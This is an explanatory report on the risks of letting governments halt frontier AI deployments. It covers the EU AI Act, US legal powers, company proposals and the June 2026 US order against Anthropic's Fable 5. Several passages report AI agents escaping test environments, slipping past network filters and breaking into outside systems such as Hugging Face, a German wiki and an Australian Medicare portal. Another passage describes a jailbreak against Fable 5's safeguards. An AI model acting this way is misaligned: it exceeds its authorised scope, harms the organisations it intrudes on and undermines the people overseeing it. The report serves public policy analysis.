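# Risks of granting governments power to stop frontier AI deployments

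## What does it mean for a government to stop an AI deployment?

A government stops an AI deployment when it uses legal power to keep an AI model from reaching users or to withdraw it once they have it. In this report, "halt authority" means a government's legal power to block, suspend, restrict or reverse a model's deployment. Regulators have held similar powers over medicines and aircraft for decades, but such powers over AI models are recent and have seldom been used. The European Union's AI Act includes one version, and a US order in June 2026 took offline Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

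### Models, deployments and danger notices

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a government's ability to stop it depends heavily on who holds the copies.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Laws need a measurable way to identify these models, and they usually use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and an amendment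 added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor proxy. One of their examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would instead cover large developers, identified by annual spending on research or computing. A poorly chosen test can leave a government unable to halt a dangerous model, however strong its power looks on paper.

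Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or an API, which other software can use to call the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Internal deployment means the developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without a public release.

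A danger threshold is a level of capability or kind of behaviour, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator treats a model as needing more than ordinary safeguards. One example is giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm. A danger notice is a report to a government that a model has crossed a danger threshold or been involved in a serious safety incident.

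### Five powers under one name

People who argue about "stopping" a model often have different acts in mind. The table separates five of them.

| Power | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing release in advance | The first release to outside users, hosted or open-weight | Internal use, unless approval also covers training; stolen copies |
| Suspending a released model | Hosted access, for a time | Internal use; weights that users have already downloaded |
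| Recalling a model | Hosted access for good, plus copies that known customers hold | Internal use, unless the order covers it; copies that nobody can trace |
| Limiting who may use it | Access for an excluded group, such as foreign nationals | Everyone else's access; internal use by permitted staff; published weights |
| Ordering a running system shut down | The computation itself, including internal runs | Stored weights, which a holder can start again elsewhere |

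Refusal in advance is familiar from other industries. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call it approval regulation and explain it through three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical research through clinical trials and review to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Mark and Scher would require similar approvals before training, before the release of weights and before API access. Timing is decisive for an open-weight model, because an order issued after release can make the developer take down its download page but cannot delete the copies that others have already downloaded.

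Suspension and recall look almost the same when the developer hosts the model, because in both cases the developer closes access on its own servers. They differ when customers hold copies. A recall then requires customers to return the model, as they would a faulty appliance, but they can make a perfect copy before returning it.

A restriction on some users can stop the whole deployment. If a government bars foreign nationals from using a model and the developer cannot tell which users are foreign, the developer may have to close the service to everyone to comply.

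A shutdown order differs from the other powers because it applies to a running system rather than a product on the market. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why someone might want this power. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Taking a product off the market would not have ended either intrusion, because both systems were running in tests.

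### Orders and pressure

A formal order has a legal basis, an addressee and a penalty for disobedience, and the addressee can usually challenge it in court. Informal pressure has none of these features but may work just as well. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a press briefing on 11 September 2026 at which a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was not an order, but a developer that delayed a European launch in response would have done what an order might have required, and would have had no decision to appeal against.

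When developers routinely behave this way, the result is de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but nobody releases a model without it for fear of the consequences.

Even a letter to one company can be binding, so a document's form is not a reliable guide to its force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once and without public rulemaking. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal survey, gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which received one on 26 August 2022 covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

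### How the EU AI Act reaches a recall

As of December 2026, the clearest legal power in force to halt AI models is European. The law covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as a significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale. The rules also cover models supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.

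The European Commission and its AI Office enforce the Act. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Enforcement normally begins with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission describes as "a first tool of choice". If dialogue does not settle the matter, the AI Office can request documents and information under *Article 91* of the Act.

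The next step is to evaluate the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Office to do this if the information already gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

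Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

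The clause on withdrawal and recall, the strongest measure on the list, is drafted more loosely than one might expect. It is subject only to the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", whereas a request to reduce a risk also depends on an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A court might well read a stricter test into the withdrawal and recall clause.

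Throughout these articles, the Commission "requests" measures, and it enforces those requests with fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the fine for ignoring a requested measure at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the text of the article applies the same 3% to those failures. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These articles don't let officials switch off a server. A developer could refuse a request for a while if it was willing to pay, and even after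 complying it could keep selling the model outside Europe.

### What the Commission has done so far

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

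The summer's escapes then became the test case. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

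Published accounts up to early December describe requests for information but no evaluation, restriction, recall or fine. This has already disappointed some people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to use the full range of measures, up to removal from the market. But four months is a short time to judge by. Christoph points out that the Commission's first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, produced no fines in their first year. He also considers the AI Office badly understaffed for its task, which could also explain a slow start.

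A more basic doubt is whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows. Lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the escaped test systems fall outside the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said instead that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Even on that reading, the law applies only after the escape, so it gives the Commission little power over a dangerous test while the test is still contained. How far the Act covers internal deployment more generally remains unsettled.

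### What American law offers

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure, incident reports and audits. These requirements help officials learn what a developer knows, but officials who receive an alarming report still need a separate legal power to stop the model.

At federal level, leaving pending bills aside, such a power would have to come from statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. LawAI surveyed them while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI was in force. Its short answer to whether they could support full oversight of frontier AI was "no", but several could reach a particular model:

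- Export controls let BIS require a licence before foreigners get access to non-public software, even if the foreigner is in the United States. Software that its maker has published without restriction generally falls outside them, so open-weight models mostly escape.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that arises at least substantially abroad. It exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether weights count.
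- The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government collect information from industry and give some work priority over other work. In theory officials could order a developer to put other projects ahead of a dangerous model, which LawAI calls an unprecedentedly aggressive use. The authorisation that LawAI describes ran to September 2025, so any later use depends on renewal.
- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Its wording arguably covers data centres, which would make it the nearest thing to a shutdown power, but no president has used it.
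- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has reached settlements that required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data.

The government could also attach safety conditions to federal contracts, though a developer could avoid them by declining the contracts. These statutes concern foreign access, consumer injury or defence needs, so a case for halting a dangerous model has to fit one of those categories. Whether the US Constitution would permit a given halt is a separate question.

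### The objections

Supporters of giving governments the power to stop AI deployments argue that a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody who receives it can act on it. Critics respond that this power would bring harms of its own.

- A government could use it to punish companies it dislikes and spare those that please it.
- The largest developers could gain influence over the regulator and turn the rules against smaller competitors.
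- Officials could decide slowly or arbitrarily, and hold back models that were safe enough.
- A halt could block a release that makes people safer, such as a model with better safeguards than the one it replaces.
- Developers who expect a danger notice to bring a halt could look for less, report less and keep more secret.
- Companies could move their work to countries without such a power.
- Foreign rivals could gain ground while domestic models wait for permission.

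## Do danger notices matter if no one can act on them?

Suppose a developer tells the government that its newest model gives substantial help to people who want to build a biological weapon, and then releases the model a week later. Officials knew about the danger and could only watch. Supporters of halt authority think cases like this are likely, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A danger notice can reveal a danger that the developer will not remove on its own.
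2. Competition rewards developers for releasing.
3. Developers' promises to hold back are unreliable.
4. Fines, lawsuits, bad publicity and lost contracts are too weak to change the decision.
5. Therefore only a legal power to halt deployment makes the notice count.

Most of this is plausible. The weak point is the word "only", which rules out every other way of changing a developer's mind and every use of a notice besides stopping the model.

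### Two proposals from June 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a government power to halt deployments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of 10 June 2026. Until then, Anthropic had mostly backed disclosure and reporting laws like California's. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work. He thinks Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, ended that uncertainty by showing that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

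Amodei now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His preferred template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests pointed to unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" deployment. A large enough penalty deters a release, so even his proposal does not strictly depend on a ban.

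Amodei wants the law to confine the power to halt deployments to the four risks and to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also warns in the essay that a government could use AI for mass surveillance, or command drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. He doubts it is safe to entrust such capable AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies, and he wants checks on both. A halt power would be a check on companies, but it would also give the government more leverage over them, and he says little in the essay about how the protections would work. Anthropic's later draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to federal judges, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

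OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, proposed a very different plan. Before public release, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

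OpenAI would keep other pressures on developers, including incident reports, annual audits, liability for severe harm, and a rule against federal agencies using unevaluated frontier models. It argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper. Yet OpenAI also writes in this plan that no one company should decide the pace of AI innovation. If every developer could overrule the evaluator, individual companies would seem to be deciding that pace.

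In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) concludes that "mandatory" evaluation on these terms is close to advisory. A developer that ignored a bad result would face embarrassment when it disclosed the findings and perhaps lawsuits after any harm. Khan thinks that combination is workable for most risks, but it is the design's weakest point for catastrophic ones because neither embarrassment nor a lawsuit prevents or reverses the disaster. The deadline rule is another weakness, since developers would escape evaluation most easily when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

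Khan also sees some merit in OpenAI's design because it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Khan treats this as a legitimate liberal value, though one that reduces safety. One problem Khan raises for both proposals is that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. Engineers can load an aircraft wing until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will escape human control. So for about half of the risks on Amodei's list, the aviation comparison supports letting an agency refuse approval but doesn't provide a standard for the agency to apply.

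In June, Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI set up only a voluntary framework for federal oversight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a critic who said the order "drew the right map" and then "stopped at the trailhead". Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would allow dangerous systems to be suspended or shut down, but Tam's *United States*, a survey of the country's new AI rules, notes that none has become law.

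### A two-developer example

An invented example shows why a developer might release a model despite a danger notice, and what would stop it from doing so. Developers A and B have each built a model with the same danger. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release its model or hold it back. The table gives each developer's net payoff (its gains minus its own costs), with A's listed first.

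| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A releases | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds, A gets 9 by releasing and 6 by holding. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 0 by holding. Either way, A gets 3 more by releasing. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 3 each, although both would have preferred to hold and get 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm to the public because the developers don't bear it.

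Now A and B each send the government a danger notice, but nobody has the power to act on it. The payoffs are unchanged, so both still release. A notice from an outside evaluator might change a developer's decision if the developer learned something new from it about what it stood to lose, for example that the model was likely to damage its customers' systems. Here the developers wrote the notices themselves, so they already knew what the notices said.

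Suppose instead that releasing a dangerous model costs the developer an amount *c*. If the other developer holds, the developer gets 9 − *c* by releasing now and 6 by holding. If the other releases, it gets 3 − *c* by releasing and 0 by holding. Holding is better in both cases once *c* is more than 3, whether the cost comes from a fine, a court award, or a damaged reputation that drives customers away. Both developers then hold and get 6 each, the same result as under a ban they both obey. So in this example, the notice can matter without a halt.

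The cost has to fall on both developers. If only A faces it, A holds back its model and gets 0, while B releases alone and gets 9. The public is still exposed to B's model, and A has a strong reason to oppose the rule.

### Do developers hold back on their own?

The example treats the decision as a single event, but real developers compete again with each new generation of models, which may give them a way out. Each can hold as long as the other does, and threaten to release in every later round if the other releases. With the payoffs above, a developer that breaks this pattern gains 3 once and loses 3 in every later round. Holding is therefore worthwhile if the developers value each round at least half as much as the one before it. A developer that expects the next model to settle the race doesn't have this reason to hold.

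Anthropic's experience fits the pessimistic version. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This roughly matches the table. A developer far ahead of its rivals can hold without giving up the market, but one level with them risks ending up with the 0. Amodei argues that an advantage of voluntary frameworks is that companies can revise them much more easily than legislators can revise a law. That helps when a rule proves useless, but it also lets a company drop a rule that hurts its business.

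OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are better evidence for voluntary restraint, because no government ordered them. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got past network filters and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,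 WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses show that developers sometimes give up a release they could have made, but they are weak evidence about how developers would treat dangers that fall mainly on people other than themselves and their customers. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other organisations, and while the press was watching. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and paying customers would be among the first to suffer from it. In the example's terms, the developer's loss from release may already have been above 3. A model that obeyed its users perfectly, and would help one of them make a pathogen, would cause the developer no such trouble until somebody used it that way.

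In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe, "as we have done before", and asks Congress for mandatory rules, but not for a government power to block a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* calls one of the post's pledges, that nobody should pursue fully self-improving AI until it is safe, "a commitment to nobody". The same is true of OpenAI's earlier pauses, because the company decided when each would begin and what it would cover, and nobody outside could have made it keep a pause in place.

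Financial commitments may make such decisions harder in future. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of it. A developer has to pay bills like these whether or not it has a new model to sell. If the bills made holding worse by 2 in the example, whatever the other developer did, release would have to be made worse by 5 instead of 3 to prevent it.

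### When is a penalty as good as a ban?

A developer discounts a penalty by the chance of having to pay it. If release would gain the developer 3 and the fine is 12, but the developer thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of paying, the expected cost is 2.4 and it releases. To set a large enough fine, officials also have to know roughly how much the developer stands to gain, and they will often guess wrong. To order a halt, they only need to judge whether the model is too dangerous.

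Reputational pressure works only if outsiders find out what happened. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's June plan would partly solve this by requiring developers to disclose what CAISI found, although developers could redact their own safety reports to protect security and trade secrets.

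A more serious flaw in liability is that it deters too little when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000 on the scale of the example. If the developer had to pay for all of it, the expected cost of release would be 10, and it would hold the model back. But if the developer's assets are worth only 100, it can lose no more than that, so the expected cost falls to 1 and it releases the model. Limited liability encourages this by design, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams argues on this basis that compensation suits harms that someone can pay for afterwards, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, but that only licensing, testing and a power to halt will work against catastrophic ones.

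That conclusion is sound for the worst cases, but bans and penalties are less distinct than it suggests, because governments usually enforce bans with penalties. The European Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal, for example, rests on fines, and a developer that expected to earn more than the fine from the release could ignore the request and pay. The main advantage of a halt is that officials can act before anyone is hurt, while the developer still has all its assets, and can penalize defiance whether or not a disaster follows.

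American law has not yet made the alternatives strong enough to rely on. OpenAI says that liability law should offer no blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm, but Khan points out that OpenAI leaves open what standard of care developers must meet, who may sue, and whether complying with the framework would count as a defence. Until legislators settle those questions, no developer can work out what a dangerous release would cost it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Truthout, argues more broadly that policy has to change companies' incentives in what they test and fix. Either a halt power or a liability rule credible to developers would change those incentives.

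### What a notice does without a halt

A notice can be enough to deal with some dangers that lie partly in other people's systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective search of its training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public.

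The agency's staff opened the email about 36 hours later. By 14 September they were checking the flaw and strengthening their defences, and on 15 September they confirmed it was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

A power to block releases would not have helped here, because the model was unreleased and the intrusion had ended in June. Services Australia needed to know about the vulnerability in its portal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, so each can now look for damage and fix the vulnerability the agent used.

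The main problem was the delay. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least four weeks before it told the people who could fix it, and during that time anyone else could have used it to get in. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". A legal duty to report would address the delay without any power to halt deployments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Lehane wants developers to give affected organisations prompt written notice.

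Such a duty is hard to draft. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A law creating this duty should also name who receives the notice. OpenAI sent the Medicare email to a general inbox, and the officials responsible for AI safety and national cybersecurity heard about it more than a week later.

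Notices can also help before anything has gone wrong. If a developer reports that a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, banks and power companies can start repairing their systems before criminals have anything comparable. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can strengthen important systems before powerful tools for attack become widespread. Early notice could let defenders use more of that period. A danger notice about biology would let health officials tell hospitals which symptoms to watch for, check supplies of treatments, and ask companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders more carefully.

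Legislators need the information too. Before 2026, Amodei supported reporting laws partly because incident reports would give lawmakers the evidence to write better-targeted rules later. Something like this has happened in Australia, where the Medicare breach led to a task force and a rapid review by government agencies, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But the process is slow, and lawmakers still debating a bill can do little about a model due for release next week.

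These benefits depend on defenders being able to act on the warning. An agency can take a faulty website offline in an afternoon, but protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Health officials would need time to prepare before the model reached the public, and a notice alone does not give them that time. OpenAI's June plan would not prevent a developer from publishing CAISI's warning and releasing the model on the same day.

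## What happened when the US government stopped a model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. This episode is the clearest example so far of a government using its power to halt a frontier model, although neither the law nor the letter to Anthropic mentioned a shutdown.

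### A voluntary review, signed ten days earlier

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

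The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, would use classified tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model qualified, give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would receive it before everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

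The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials can't cite the order as the legal basis for a licensing system, but a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. BIS, the export control bureau, therefore kept all of its authority, and used it ten days later.

### From release to shutdown

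Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

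On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

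Accounts of that Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. These accounts could both be accurate if the call followed a morning of persuasion, in which case Anthropic knew what officials wanted well before the 90 minutes began.

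Three calls with about six senior officials followed, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. The officials included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and posed no serious threat. Politico reports that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also said Amodei refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Sacks denied that the action was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

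Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, of the kind BIS had sent Nvidia in 2022. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. The 90-minute deadline that many reports mention was given by telephone, while the formal order took effect immediately.

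### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

US export controls also cover foreigners inside the United States, because giving them the technology counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had to deny access to people such as a Canadian engineer working in Chicago, and to its own foreign employees. The company says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order left it no time to build one.

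The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) correctly stresses that the directive "did not order a general public shutdown", but officials had asked for one earlier that day. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Officials probably at least foresaw the effect on American users, even though the legal tool they chose concerns foreigners.

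In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar future order and keep serving Americans, but it would have to collect identity documents or something like them from all its users.

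Officials and their allies also gave different conditions for ending the order. Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the jailbreak so that Fable could return. The official who spoke to Axios said its return depended on the government's defences. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak, but it could not control how quickly federal agencies secured their networks.

### The dispute over the evidence

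Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the administration believed the jailbreak let Fable's users reach Mythos's stronger hacking abilities. Digital Today reports that officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings before acting and judged the evidence sufficient. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global's coverage of the hearing (2026), he said such assessments happen at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

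Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected someone eventually would. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

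By 30 June, Anthropic had run its own comparison, in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable had. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, taking Fable offline left the same help available elsewhere. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but another laboratory with Amazon's report could repeat its tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than a hundred security experts and executives also objected in an open letter.

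The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what Amazon had produced with the jailbreak, while officials were worried about what the safeguards were holding back. Anthropic's own description of that is alarming. It says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A small breach within days of release could mean a bigger one was coming.

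Anthropic responds that it designed Fable to withstand small breaches. It set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those requests. This design is sensible and fits the comparison with weaker models. Testing would be needed to show whether a determined attacker could have gone further, and the government has published neither the NSA's review nor any test results of its own. CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the order was necessary, though the researchers may have reached that view only after the order took effect.

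### How the controls came off

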